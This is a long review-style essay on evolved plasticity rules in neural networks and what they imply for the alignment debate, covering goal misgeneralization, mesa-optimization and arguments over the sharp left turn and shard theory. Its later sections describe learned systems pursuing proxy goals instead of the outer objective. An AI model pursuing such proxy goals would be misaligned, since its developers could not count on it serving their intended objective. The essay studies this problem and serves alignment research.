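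In one task, networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the inherited weights performed no better before training than they had at the start. But a network with these weights reached the target accuracy in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for a network without this evolutionary history.

Networks usually learn to distinguish broad groups, such as plants and animals, before finer ones, such as birds and fish, but the evolved networks learned to distinguish all levels at about the same time. A reviewer for the journal eLife suggested that evolution may simply have made the network's internal patterns for different items more distinct, which would make the items easier to label.

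The reviewers thought the method was probably a rediscovery of ES-MAML, which also uses evolution to find starting weights for gradient descent, and noted that research on how evolution and learning interact goes back to Hinton and Nowlan in the 1980s. They also expected the results to depend heavily on the amount of training per generation, which was 100 passes in the task about plants and animals. One reviewer wanted the networks to evolve on a range of tasks, because they had evolved and learned on the same one. The editors called the study useful and its evidence incomplete.

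The same reviewer asked how much selection contributed and proposed a comparison with networks that repeatedly undergo brief training and random noise. Those networks would inherit trained weights, unlike networks in the original method. Choosing the parents at random would give a closer comparison. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 per generation, so over 4,000 generations without selection, the accumulated noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.63, much larger than the starting weights, which were all between −0.1 and 0.1. Networks with very small starting weights often learn slowly and in stages, so the growth of the weights could explain part of both the faster learning and the change in order.

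### A mathematical guarantee and its assumptions

These experiments leave open whether combining evolution with plasticity should work in general. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* gives a mathematical guarantee for a simplified case in which evolution chooses a network's wiring and a reward-modulated rule adjusts its weights. The guarantee concerns regret, which is the system's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed combination of wiring and weights, chosen with hindsight. Over T rounds, the expected regret is at most:

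C·D·U·√T + √(T · ln M / 2)

M is the number of possible wirings, D limits how far apart two sets of weights can be, and U limits the size of a single update. C describes how well the plasticity rule's updates correspond to real improvements. The first term comes from learning the weights and the second from finding the right wiring.

Suppose C·D·U is 10 and there are 100 possible wirings. After 10,000 rounds, the bound on total regret is about 1,150, or 0.115 per round. After a million rounds, it is about 11,500, or 0.0115 per round. The average loss therefore approaches that of the best fixed choice.

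Some of the assumptions are technical, such as limits on rewards, weights and activity. Others simplify evolution considerably. The set of possible wirings is finite, the algorithm receives the loss of every wiring in each round, and a smooth selection formula replaces mutation and reproduction.

The most important assumption is that following the plasticity rule reduces the actual loss, up to the constant C. This assumes most of what an experiment would need to show. In the grown networks that balanced a pole, Hebbian updates with a positive η and no decay severely harmed competent controllers. The proof also assumes that weights carry over from one round to the next, but the algorithm draws new random weights at the start of each episode.

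The experiments used these random starts, and the researchers chose the plasticity rules and tuned the learning rate by hand. Over 30 runs per task, this method reached significantly higher final fitness than NEAT, a standard method that evolves both wiring and weights, on three of four control tasks. On the fourth, balancing a pole, all versions reached the maximum. PPO and another standard reinforcement learning method did better on the two walking and hopping tasks.

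The comparison uses the best score in a population, and each network had only one episode per generation. With random starting weights, a high score may partly reflect a lucky draw. Retesting the best wirings with new weights would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Where the competence is stored

Removing plasticity from a finished network shows whether that network depends on it. To test whether the task requires plasticity, researchers can evolve new networks without it. When Urzelai and Floreano switched off plasticity in an evolved robot, its score fell to zero, but the robot had evolved with plasticity. Miconi's networks evolved without plasticity for 1,000 generations and still failed, which is stronger evidence that their task requires it. The networks that grew from a genome easily evolved a solution without plasticity, so plasticity that helps a given network may still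 be unnecessary for the task.

The evidence about innate weights is less clear. Miconi's evolved and unevolved networks differed in both their innate weights and their plasticity coefficients, so comparing them doesn't show how much the innate weights contributed. Randomizing only the innate weights of an evolved network, as Nolfi and Parisi did with parts of their robot's network, would help isolate their effect.

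Miconi concludes that his networks also needed recurrence. The order of events in a trial supports this, even without a control experiment. The plastic connections change only after the answer, so neural activity must carry the memory of the first stimulus until the response. After a lifetime of match-to-sample, activity at the time of the response encoded the individual stimuli slightly less reliably than before, which makes sense because the answer depends only on whether they match.

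Evolution had prepared these networks to learn match-to-sample, but the reward signal, not their genomes, specified it as the task. If the program had rewarded the opposite answers, the same network would have had to learn those instead, starting from the same innate weights.

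## Whether the agents pursue the outer objective in new conditions

Whether an agent keeps raising the outer score in a held-out condition depends on what has changed and on what its inputs indicate about the change. Unlike the networks that learned match-to-sample, Najarro and Risi's walking robot had no input showing what the program was rewarding.

### Three possible outcomes

An agent in a held-out condition can still score well on the outer objective, lose its competence, or competently do something else. Suppose evolution has selected a robot for the distance it walks east, and the experimenters then lengthen one of its legs. If the robot walks 900 units east, it still scores well. If it falls over, it has lost its competence. If it walks 900 units north with a steady gait, it can still walk but no longer does what evolution selected it for. Falling over and walking north both score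 about zero, so the experimenters can't distinguish them by the score alone.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from reinforcement learning in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. During training, nobody could have distinguished this from learning to pursue the coin.

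*CoinRun* (2023) calls this problem goal misgeneralization and defines it formally. An agent trained on a reward R misgeneralizes if it behaves like a maximizer of another reward, R′, in both the training and test environments, but like a maximizer of R only in training. The paper calls R′ the agent's behavioral objective. In the coin example, R′ could be a reward for moving right.

To apply this idea to the robot, experimenters would have to record more than its score. They could measure how far it walks in each direction, how often it falls, whether it heads the same way in lifetimes that begin with different random weights, and whether it returns to its heading after being pushed. Frequent falls and scattered headings would suggest that the robot had lost competence, whereas a steady gait and a return to the same heading after pushes would suggest that it was still competent but produced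 a different result. A score of −900 would be more informative than a score of zero, because a robot needs a working gait to walk that far west.

Najarro and Risi measured how far the robot travelled along a single axis. Some of their evolved rules failed on the robot with the damaged left leg, but a robot could cover a short distance along that axis either because it stumbled or because it veered off. Given the damage, lost competence is the simpler explanation, though the distances don't establish it.

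Selection acts on behavior, so it does not determine whether agents will pursue the outer objective in new conditions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) explains that training selects systems by their outputs on the training data, not directly for any objective inside them. Two robots that walk equally far east during evolution get the same fitness, even if one would turn north in a new body.

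### What the tests changed

Most held-out tests of plastic networks changed the agent's body, its surroundings or its task. One further study belongs with them, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, who gave evolved simulated bees new kinds of flowers. The main tests sort as follows:

| What changed | Studies | What guided the agents |
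|---|---|---|
| Body | Najarro and Risi; Palm and colleagues (walking robot); Pedersen and Risi; Dittrich and colleagues; Leung and colleagues | Evolved rules and ordinary sensors |
| Environment | Urzelai and Floreano; Orchard and Wang; Palm and colleagues (car); Hammami and colleagues; Niv and colleagues | Mostly the same, plus a nectar input for the bees and a fitness signal for Hammami's robot |
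| Task | Chalmers; Hoke; Tonelli and Mouret; Miconi; Miconi and Kay; Levine and colleagues; Proroković | Correct answers or feedback |
| What earns the score, with a sign of it in the inputs | Li and colleagues (walking direction) | Signals that differed between directions |
| What earns the score, with no sign of it in the inputs | None of these studies | Nothing |

The tests with new bodies and environments kept the same scoring criterion, and the tests with new tasks changed the feedback to match the new correct answers. An agent could fail any of these tests because it had lost competence. Success shows only that the agent can reach a familiar kind of target, or one that its inputs specify, in new conditions.

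### Agents without a reward input

When only the scoring function changes, and the agent has no reward input, no experiment is necessary. Consider what happens in one step of the walking robot's lifetime:

```
readings     come from the body and its surroundings
outputs      come from the readings and the weights
movement     comes from the outputs and the laws of physics
new weights  come from the old weights, the activities and the evolved rule
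```

The score is not part of this loop. If the starting weights come from the same distribution as before, and the body, sensors and surroundings are the same, then the first readings, outputs, movement and weight change also have the same distribution, and so does every later step. The distribution of whole lifetimes therefore stays the same even if the experimenters change what they score.

If P(b) is the probability of a behavior b under the old conditions, and G(b) is the new score for that behavior, the agent's average new score is:

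average of G = Σ P(b) · G(b)

Experimenters can estimate whether agents pursue the outer objective in new conditions by rescoring old recordings. For example, Najarro and Risi rewarded their robot for walking in one direction, which we can call east, and it averaged 1,051 units with its body intact. If they had scored distance west instead, the robot would still have walked east in every lifetime, averaging −1,051.

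Palm and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot adapt to a changed reward function during a lifetime because they never observe the reward, so all the training and test tasks had to share one reward function. They note that common tests of meta-reinforcement learning do change the reward function between training and testing. Palm and colleagues suggest letting reward control the Hebbian changes, and Najarro and Risi propose adding a reward input so that agents can adapt to new goals.

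The argument doesn't depend on how the network stores information, so it applies equally to fixed-weight and recurrent networks. It also works in reverse. Li and colleagues' walking robots adapted to directions that had not counted toward fitness, so some information about the required direction must have reached their networks.

The robot's behavior does not show that it "wants" to go east, because walking east may always have coincided with walking forward from the starting position during evolution. If someone turned the robot to face north at the start of a lifetime, it might turn east or walk north. Its position and velocity readings could have supported either behavior. Changing the score cannot reveal which it would do, because the robot would behave the same way in both cases.

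### An input at one square and the score at another

Agents with a reward input can respond to a new target, but only if the input reveals it. In most experiments, the input and the outer score agree perfectly. Suppose a maze agent's reward input always fires on the same square where its score rises. The hypothesis that the agent returns to wherever the input fires then predicts the same paths, with the same probabilities, as the hypothesis that it returns to wherever the score rises. Watching more lifetimes under these conditions can't change how likely an observer thinks one hypothesis is relative to the other.

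Miconi and colleagues used a maze with a hidden 10-point reward for gradient-trained plastic networks. Suppose the reward input in this maze fires at square A, which also sends the agent to a random place as usual, but the program adds 10 points to the score whenever the agent enters square B. The agent receives no signal at square B that it has scored.

For the agent, this lifetime is identical to an ordinary one with the reward at A. It will therefore behave as it would in that ordinary lifetime and learn to return to A. If it enters A 20 times and happens to cross B twice, it scores 20 points, although the same path would normally have earned 200. (Both figures leave out the small penalties for walking into walls.)

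The same reasoning gives exact numbers for the single T-maze of Soltoggio and colleagues. Suppose that the experimenters swap the readings for its two rewards, so that the agent's input is 1.0 in the arm that adds 0.2 to the score, and 0.2 in the arm that adds 1.0. The two possible rewards in each trial add up to 1.2, or 120 over 100 trials. An ideal learner that would normally score 98.8 now collects all the rewards that it would normally have missed:

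120 − 98.8 = 21.2

An agent that always visits the same arm and ignores the input still averages 60. The ability to learn lowers the score by almost 39 points when the readings are swapped.

These outcomes follow from the design of the tasks, and they don't show whether the agents pursue the input itself or pursue the score and use the input only as evidence of where it rises. Both kinds of agent would behave the same way, because the input is their only evidence. To distinguish them, the scored square needs a second sign. Suppose that throughout evolution, a lamp that the agent can see also lights the square where the input fires. In the test, the lamp and the scoring move to B, while the input fires at A. The agent follows the input if it keeps returning to A, and the lamp if it settles at B.

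Even an agent that settles at B has only followed another sign. If the experimenters then moved the lamp, but not the scoring, to a third square, the agent would presumably go there. An agent never has direct contact with the outer score during its lifetime, so "pursuing the score" can only mean that its behavior keeps raising the score when various signs no longer coincide with it. Agents can do this to varying degrees.

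The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes a similar test that Hubinger suggested in 2019. Researchers would train an agent that receives its previous reward as an input, then alter that input and measure how the agent's behavior changes. The survey noted that direct empirical studies of this kind of question were scarce. No published experiment appears to have separated the reward input from fitness in agents with evolved plasticity rules. Many of these agents already have a reward input, so the test would require little more than changing the program that supplies it.

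### A visible cue instead of a reward

A network can also evolve its own way of detecting success. *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) evolved networks with the kind of modulatory neurons that Soltoggio and colleagues introduced. The agents moved through a branching maze that they saw as small grayscale images. One of the maze's end points was the goal, and the image there contained a bright square. The program used the reward to compute fitness but never gave it to the network.

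In each trial of 100 episodes, the goal moved once, between episodes 35 and 65. The best agents found it, kept returning to it and searched again after it moved. In some evolved networks, certain neurons were active when the bright square was visible and nearly silent otherwise, or switched between positive and negative activity. Some successful networks had no obvious detectors of this kind. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues call the ability to recognize the cue "inborn knowledge" because it evolved and agents didn't have to learn it during their lifetimes.

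Evolution linked the agent's behavior to the bright square. If an experimenter put the square at an end point that no longer earned anything, the agent would receive the same images as in an ordinary trial with the goal there. It would go to the square episode after episode and score nothing. This would be a clear example of competent behavior with a different result, by the same reasoning as for the maze with squares A and B.

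*What is inner alignment?* describes a subtler failure in a thought experiment. An agent learns during training to estimate rewards from its observations, and must rely on these estimates when no reward is available. If the observations change in the test, the estimates may be wrong, and the agent then optimizes for the wrong thing. In the branching maze, for example, the detectors might respond to a bright patch of wall as well as to the square. Finding out what the evolved neurons detect would require a test with new images.

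### When learning works against reproduction

In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) studied a population in which reward and reproductive success diverged. Their agents used evolved decision trees instead of neural networks, and a standard reinforcement learning method adjusted each agent's preferences during its life. The program computed no fitness score. Agents lived on a grid with edible and poisonous plants, died when they ran out of energy or grew too old, and reproduced only if two of them chose to mate.

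At first, the reward for each action was the energy the agent gained or lost from it. When two agents mated, each gave a third of its energy to the child, so agents that tried mating learned to avoid it. They came to reproduce about once every 3,000 time steps, while the average age in the population was only about 1,000. The population had almost died out after about 15,000 steps. Without lifetime learning, it had lasted only about 1,000 steps, so learning prolonged the population's survival even though it discouraged reproduction.

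Griffioen and colleagues then replaced the energy-based reward for mating with a fixed one, and the population survived. Even a fixed reward of zero was enough, because almost every other action except eating cost energy and so had a negative reward. Many of the surviving agents learned to save energy by doing nothing, and the population could persist without becoming good at avoiding poison. In a milder environment, where the population could survive without learning, agents that learned still mated much less often than agents that did not.

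This is the closest experiment to the missing test, and it shows that lifetime learning can follow a reward even when this reduces reproduction. But the agents had no evolved plasticity rule, and the experimenters chose the reward. The conflict between reward and reproduction was also present from the start and did not depend on a held-out condition. Evolution could change the decision trees but not the reward, so the result doesn't show what would happen if rewards evolved too. Griffioen and colleagues suggest encoding the size of the mating reward in the genome.

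In other simulations, the rewards themselves evolve. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherit a slightly altered copy of their parent's reward function, learn to maximize it and die of hunger or old age. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution if maximizing it also maximizes fitness. According to the paper, evolution slowly produces this alignment, but when many agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on what the others do, so the rewards may never stop changing.

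*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) describes a 2009 study by Singh and colleagues, who searched through many possible reward functions and scored each by the fitness of the agents that learned from it. The best reward function could differ from the one that the fitness function suggested. One likely reason is that an agent with a short life benefits from rewards for useful intermediate steps. Those steps may stop being useful in a new environment, but the agent would still find them rewarding.

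### Foraging bees that avoid risk

Niv and colleagues' simulated bees developed a preference that nobody had selected for. Each bee flew over a field of blue and yellow flowers, made 100 landings and drank any nectar it found. Fitness was the average amount of nectar per landing. The genome had 28 genes, which set the starting weights, the wiring, how the bee chose its direction, and a plasticity rule of the four-term ABCD form. Some genes could make the weight changes depend on other signals, including nectar.

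During evolution, flowers of one color always contained 0.7 microliters of nectar, while a fifth of the flowers of the other color contained 1 microliter and the rest had none, an average of 0.2. The better color varied between generations and switched once midway through each bee's life. Five of ten evolutionary runs produced bees that learned which color was better. In the other five, the bees learned nothing from nectar and had only an inherited tendency to avoid landing on bare ground.

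Niv and colleagues then tested 200 bees from the successful runs on two colors of flowers. One color always held 0.5 microliters, and the other held 1 microliter in half of its flowers. A bee's choice of color could not change its expected intake, but the bees clearly preferred the constant flowers. Real bumblebees showed a similar preference in an earlier experiment. They made about 85% of their visits to flowers that always held 2 microliters, although flowers that held 6 microliters a third of the time had the same average.

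The constant flower had always been the better one for the bees' ancestors, so evolution might have built in a preference for constant flowers. To rule this out, the researchers evolved new bees in a field where both colors were constant, one with 0.8 microliters and the other with 0.3. These bees and their ancestors had never encountered a variable flower, but they also preferred constant flowers when given the choice.

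The preference comes from the way the bees learn. In simplified form, each color has a weight W that represents the nectar the bee expects from it, and each landing moves the weight toward the amount R that the bee finds there:

W ← W + η(R − W)

Successful bees evolved learning rates η of around 0.8, which suits an environment where the better color can switch at any time. Suppose a bee expects 0.5 microliters from both colors. One empty variable flower lowers its expectation for that color to 0.1, and the bee then mostly visits the constant color, so it rarely corrects its low estimate. If the bee instead finds a full variable flower, its expectation rises to 0.9 and it keeps visiting that color, but it soon comes across an empty flower.

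A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let η be 1, so that a bee's expectation equals the last amount it found, and let the bee choose the color with the higher expectation 90% of the time:

| After the last visit to a variable flower | Chance of choosing the variable color per landing | Average time until the expectation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, expectation 0 | 10% | 20 landings |
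| Full, expectation 1 | 90% | 2.2 landings |

The bee has the low expectation nine tenths of the time, so it visits variable flowers on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of its landings. Niv and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild assumptions about how a bee chooses, any learning rate above zero makes it visit the variable flower less than half the time, and higher rates strengthen the effect. When they fixed the evolved bees' learning rate at different values, the bees' visits followed this pattern. A small wheeled robot that used one of the evolved networks also preferred the constant color.

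The bees therefore had a consistent preference that fitness had not rewarded, but it did not conflict with fitness in this test because both colors yielded the same average. To create a conflict, an experimenter could fill 60% of the variable flowers, which would raise their average to 0.6 microliters. In the simple model above, the bee would still visit them on only 21% of its landings and collect about 0.52 microliters per landing. A bee that chose at random would collect 0.55, and one that always chose the variable color would collect 0.6.

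In another of their tests, the choice of color did affect how much nectar the bees collected. Flowers of both colors contained either 1 microliter or nothing, but 80% of one color's flowers were full and only 40% of the other's. The bees chose the better color slightly less than twice as often as the other, close to the two-to-one ratio of the probabilities. At exactly two to one, a bee averages 0.67 microliters, compared with 0.8 if it always chooses the better color. Part of this loss was unavoidable, because the colors switched halfway through and a bee that never explored would have missed the change. The bees still raised the outer score above chance, although their rule was tuned to a world in which recent landings were a better guide.

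### Whether these networks have goals

Such small networks may not have goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what an optimizer shaped it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. The walking robot's purpose is to cover distance. Its network turns sensor readings into motor commands and weight changes, but there is no evidence that it compares possible outcomes and picks one. On this view, a robot that walks the wrong way has malfunctioned, and there is no need to ask what goal it was pursuing.

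A possible reply is to define a goal by how the agent behaves when an observer makes a change that would normally prevent a result. The agent has the goal if it changes its behavior in a way that restores the result. This requires no assumptions about what happens inside the network. The agents that found the large reward again after it moved in the double T-maze meet this standard. Floreano and Urzelai's robot does not meet it for the goal of being under a lit lamp, because it turned on the spot when the lamp went out.

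A purely behavioral definition of a goal can apply to any behavior, because for any agent one can construct a reward that gives 1 point for whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 for anything else. A robot lying on its back would get a perfect score under such a reward. The formal definition in *CoinRun* has this weakness if R′ can be any reward, and only the added requirement that the agent act capably excludes such cases. A useful description of a goal must also be much shorter than a list of the agent's reactions and must predict how the agent will respond to untried interventions.

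The bees show how a plausible goal can fail this requirement. They preferred a certain 0.5 microliters of nectar to an even chance of 1. An observer might explain this as economists usually explain risk aversion, by assuming that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. But the reward input in the bees' network rises in direct proportion to the nectar. The explanation also fits poorly with the bees' choices between flowers that were full 80% or 40% of the time. Any agent that prefers more nectar to less should favor the 80% color once it has identified it, however it values each additional drop, yet the bees kept visiting the other color about a third of the time. A high learning rate explains both results and predicts what happens when someone changes the rate.

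If goals are defined by how behavior responds to intervention, the T-maze agents can be said to have them, and so, more loosely, can the bees, because their behavior shifts when the source of reward moves. The same evidence ties those goals to the signals the agents receive. The case is weaker for the walking robot, which resumed walking after the experimenters held it in place. This shows that its rules can restore a gait. Starting the robot in different orientations would show whether they also restore its direction of travel.

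## The argument that evolution built learning machinery rather than values

The bees and the T-maze agents followed the signals they received, and only the design of each experiment tied those signals to fitness. Something similar may be true of people. Natural selection favored whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly or through relatives. Yet few people have this as a goal, and many use contraception. Some AI researchers treat this gap as a warning about AI systems, which are also produced by optimization. Others answer that evolution never set people's goals directly and gave them only the means to acquire goals.

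### The warning and the reply

*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses humans as an example of optimizers produced by another optimizer, evolution. People can do very badly by evolution's standard, for instance by choosing not to have children. The paper also explains why selection might favor substitute goals, such as avoiding pain. A baby that stubs its toe can react to the pain at once, whereas a baby that cared only about the frequency of its genes would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects that frequency.

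Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on the dangers of AI, rely on the same comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases their argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), knowing how selection or training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in other conditions. It would have been hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception, and they argue that developers will find it just as hard to predict what a much more powerful AI will want.

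The reply has four premises:

1. Natural selection changes genomes, and a genome holds nothing that an individual has learned.
2. Genomes specify learning rules, rough wiring and reward circuits, but few adult values.
3. Adult values form during life, as this machinery responds to experience.
4. Ordinary AI training adjusts the weights of the network itself, so it does not have these two levels.

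If all four hold, the gap between human goals and genetic fitness says little about networks whose weights an optimizer trains directly.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend the first and last premises. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. The quirks of the final network are hard to predict from the outer objective, but this gives little reason to expect the same difficulty with a network that developers train directly on known data. They consider gradient descent closer to learning in the brain than to evolution because gradient descent, like learning in the brain, acts on the connections that determine behavior.

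Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems modeled on the brain might behave, makes the same comparison in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He likens the genome to the code that trains a game-playing agent, a person's lifetime to the training run, and the adult to the trained agent. He compares evolution to an outer search over a few adjustable settings in that code. In a discussion titled *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Byrnes says that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime.

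### Two claims about human history

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, made two separate claims about evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023). One is about how fast human abilities grew, and the other is about where human values come from. A sharp left turn is a predicted event in which an AI system's abilities suddenly become far more general while the methods that kept it aligned with its developers' intentions stop working.

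Pope attributes the speed of human progress to culture. In most species, he argues, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. *A lens on the sharp left turn* describes the lost learning as a store of wasted effort that culture made usable. Pope sees no comparable store in AI training, because developers put most of their computation into one large run and keep the resulting weights.

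That history is open to dispute. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn, through imitation and parental teaching, so this ability alone cannot explain why only humans advanced so rapidly. Language, or some other discovery that made culture accumulate, may have mattered more. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz also compares AI systems that help to build their successors with humans who learned to teach one another, which would make a rapid AI takeoff more like the human case than Pope allows. The plasticity experiments cannot help settle this dispute, because the evolving populations had no culture and in most cases the program discarded each network's learned weights at the end of its life.

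Pope's claim about values could be true even if he is wrong about culture. A person alive today is not an ancient human who finished learning on the savanna and then moved to a city. Each person starts with a new brain and learns in the modern world from birth:

```
training, then a test:   train in A  ->  put the same system in B
humans, on Pope's view:  train in A  ->  train a fresh copy in B
```

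On this view, people today differ from their ancestors because their training was different, so the difference does not show how a system behaves after training. For example, if one of Chalmers's networks uses the delta rule and receives reversed training signals, it learns the reverse of the usual task, and nobody would say that the rule had generalized badly.

The plasticity experiments also show the limits of this distinction. Chalmers trained a fresh network on each new task, yet rules that had evolved on a single task did barely better than chance. New training in new conditions can therefore go wrong because of how selection shaped the learning machinery. Pope's distinction makes the human case uninformative only if the inherited machinery is fairly general.

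Mowshowitz also asks why anyone should be reassured if everything depends on how the inner learning process works and what data it receives, since developers will keep training more capable systems with new data and techniques. A defender can answer that developers choose the data and techniques, while evolution had no influence over what a child would experience 100,000 years later. The question then becomes how well developers choose, rather than what evolution did.

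### What a genome can specify

Much of the case for the second premise comes from shard theory, an account of human values that Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, summarizes and criticizes the theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022). Shard theory holds that human values are learned tendencies that become active in particular situations and grow out of crude reward circuits that the genome specifies. It assumes that most brain circuits start out largely random.

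Turner's argument about the genome begins with the fear of death. A child learns the concept of death, which takes shape somewhere in the brain in a form that depends on the child's experience. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to build a circuit that recognizes when a person is thinking about it, but the concept has no predictable location. Taste receptors and the nerve cells of the retina do, so genes can attach a reward to sweetness or perhaps to the rough outline of a face.

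For example, some brain areas take on very different functions in people who are blind from birth. These people still care about others, even though a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person might well miss that concept in their brains.

Miller thinks that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out the evolution of spines, hearts and retinas. Genes have no access to the finished organs, yet evolution produced all of them. Genetic variants only have to build slightly different bodies, and selection keeps those that work. This is a good reply to the claim that evolution must read a design back into the genome. It is weaker against Turner's narrower point, because a spine grows in the same place in every body, while a learned concept may form in different places in different brains.

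A stronger objection is that genes may be able to influence reactions to a learned concept without specifying where the brain stores it. Animals had circuits for regulating hunger and responding to danger long before they had large brains. A learning brain receives signals from these older circuits and learns what predicts them. The sight of an armed stranger can then trigger the body's response to danger, although no gene contains a description of weapons. It is unclear how many human values depend on links of this kind.

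The size of the genome also limits what it can specify. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, estimate that the genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. A reply posted under *The heritability of human values* puts the number of synapses in the brain at about 100 trillion. Even if the whole genome described the brain, there would be only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The same reply estimates that describing innate reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions.

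By these figures, the genome is too small to list adult values in full, but it could easily hold a few dozen strong preferences.

### What the random starts can and cannot show

The 1996 wheeled robots and Najarro and Risi's networks show that, for some tasks, an outer optimizer can produce competent behavior by passing on rules instead of weights. They are not evidence that animal brains start out random, because the experimenters set the starting weights at random and did not let them evolve. Testing whether evolution would leave starting weights random requires letting them evolve, and experiments that did so gave mixed results. Nolfi and Parisi's robots needed their inherited starting weights to learn. Najarro and Risi's walking robot did no better when its starting weights also evolved. In Hoke's experiment, inherited weights became less useful as the number of tasks grew, though a harder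 search could explain this.

If these results carry over to animals at all, they suggest that brains have innate drives for things that stay constant across generations and learn the rest. Sugar supplied energy and injuries did harm in every generation, so selection favored innate reactions to them. The locations of fruit trees changed too often for that. A brain with this mix of innate drives and learning would be closer to the one Byrnes describes than to one that is random apart from a little reward circuitry.

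The second premise also depends on a contrast between learning rules and behavior that does not always hold. A set of ABCD rules can store a finished controller in its D constants, which fixes the behavior before the lifetime begins. If an animal's genes worked like this, evolution would have specified only plasticity rules, but it would be misleading to conclude that it had left the animal's values open.

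A defender of the argument can appeal to the genome's limited size. Najarro and Risi gave their robot five coefficients for every connection, which no real genome could do for a human brain. The genome therefore can't store a controller in that much detail, but it could store something coarser. Pedersen and Risi's robot could walk with 384 rules, although it also needed a long list to assign them to connections. Chalmers's single-task rules stored a narrow competence in 35 bits. A few hundred genes that set different learning rules in different brain regions could likewise bias an animal toward particular habits. The argument therefore requires the premise that the inherited learning rules are general, not just that evolution produced learning rules.

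### Innate drives and inherited differences

Serious proponents of the argument agree that evolution shaped what animals find rewarding. Pain, hunger and the taste of sugar are standard examples in shard theory and in Byrnes's work. Miller points out that even the most radical behaviorists of the twentieth century, who explained nearly all behavior by learning, accepted a few innate rewards. The dispute is over how many innate drives there are and how much of an adult's values they determine.

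In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated animals whose rewards evolved instead of being supplied by the experimenters. Each animal inherited an evaluation network with fixed weights, which scored how good its situation was, and an action network, which learned to reach situations that scored higher. Animals that gathered enough energy reproduced. Evolution therefore produced a standard of good and bad as well as a means of learning to meet it.

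The agents that Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues evolved similarly had some neurons that detected the bright square marking the goal before the agents had learned anything. In these experiments, evolution built both learning machinery and something for the agents to pursue. Whether to call this a value or a reward circuit is partly a matter of terminology. In practice, it matters how closely the innate standard constrains what the agent ends up pursuing, and in the branching maze it constrained it tightly.

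Miller's main evidence comes from behavior genetics. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that is associated with genetic variation. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, where the average heritability was 0.49 and growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. He also cites a heritability of about 0.40 for the main dimensions of personality and reports moderate heritability for religious, moral and political values. For many traits, heritability rises between childhood and adulthood, but Miller thinks shard theory implies that it should fall as experience accumulates.

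These findings count against the idea that the brain starts blank and gets its values from family upbringing, but they do not show that genes encode the values themselves. Niv and colleagues' bees, for example, were averse to risk because they had a high learning rate. Suppose a population of bees inherits different learning rates and forages in the same field. The bees' attitudes to risk will then differ mostly for genetic reasons, so heritability will be high. Yet no gene encodes an attitude to risk or to uncertain flowers, and every bee learned its preference.

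Heritability also does not measure what everyone in a population has in common. If all the children in a society learn that lending money at interest is wrong and grow up believing it, there is no variation for genes or families to explain, so twin studies within that society would miss the influence of its culture. Miller's evidence is thus compatible with a modest form of the third premise, in which values develop through learning and genes affect how each person learns. It counts against the stronger claim that experience alone determines a person's values.

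### How far experience determines values

Barnett and colleagues come close to that stronger position. They argue that training has predictable results. For example, a person raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They conclude that people do get what they train for, as long as the training acts on the brain itself.

Their example suits their purpose because it concerns a single belief that everyone around the child shares. Byrnes gives examples that are harder to predict. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo, and nobody could have predicted this in detail from their reward circuits. Learned values can be predictable when a person's surroundings consistently encourage them, and surprising otherwise.

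Yudkowsky and Soares accept that culture shaped human values, but in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to the book, they argue that it did so only because of how it interacted with the particular brains that humans have. They suggest that people wince at someone else's injury because evolution reused the machinery for one's own feelings to predict those of others. An AI system that has to model humans from the outside has no such shortcut, so giving it a human upbringing would not be enough to give it human values.

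The plasticity experiments support the idea that the same experience can have different effects in different learners. Miconi's unevolved networks learned almost nothing from the kinds of stimuli and rewards that the evolved ones learned from. Even networks with the same design can learn differently. Two of Miconi and Kay's ranking networks could handle single lists but, unlike the more successful ones, could not link them. Likewise, a child and an AI system could agree in every situation their teachers tried and still have learned different things.

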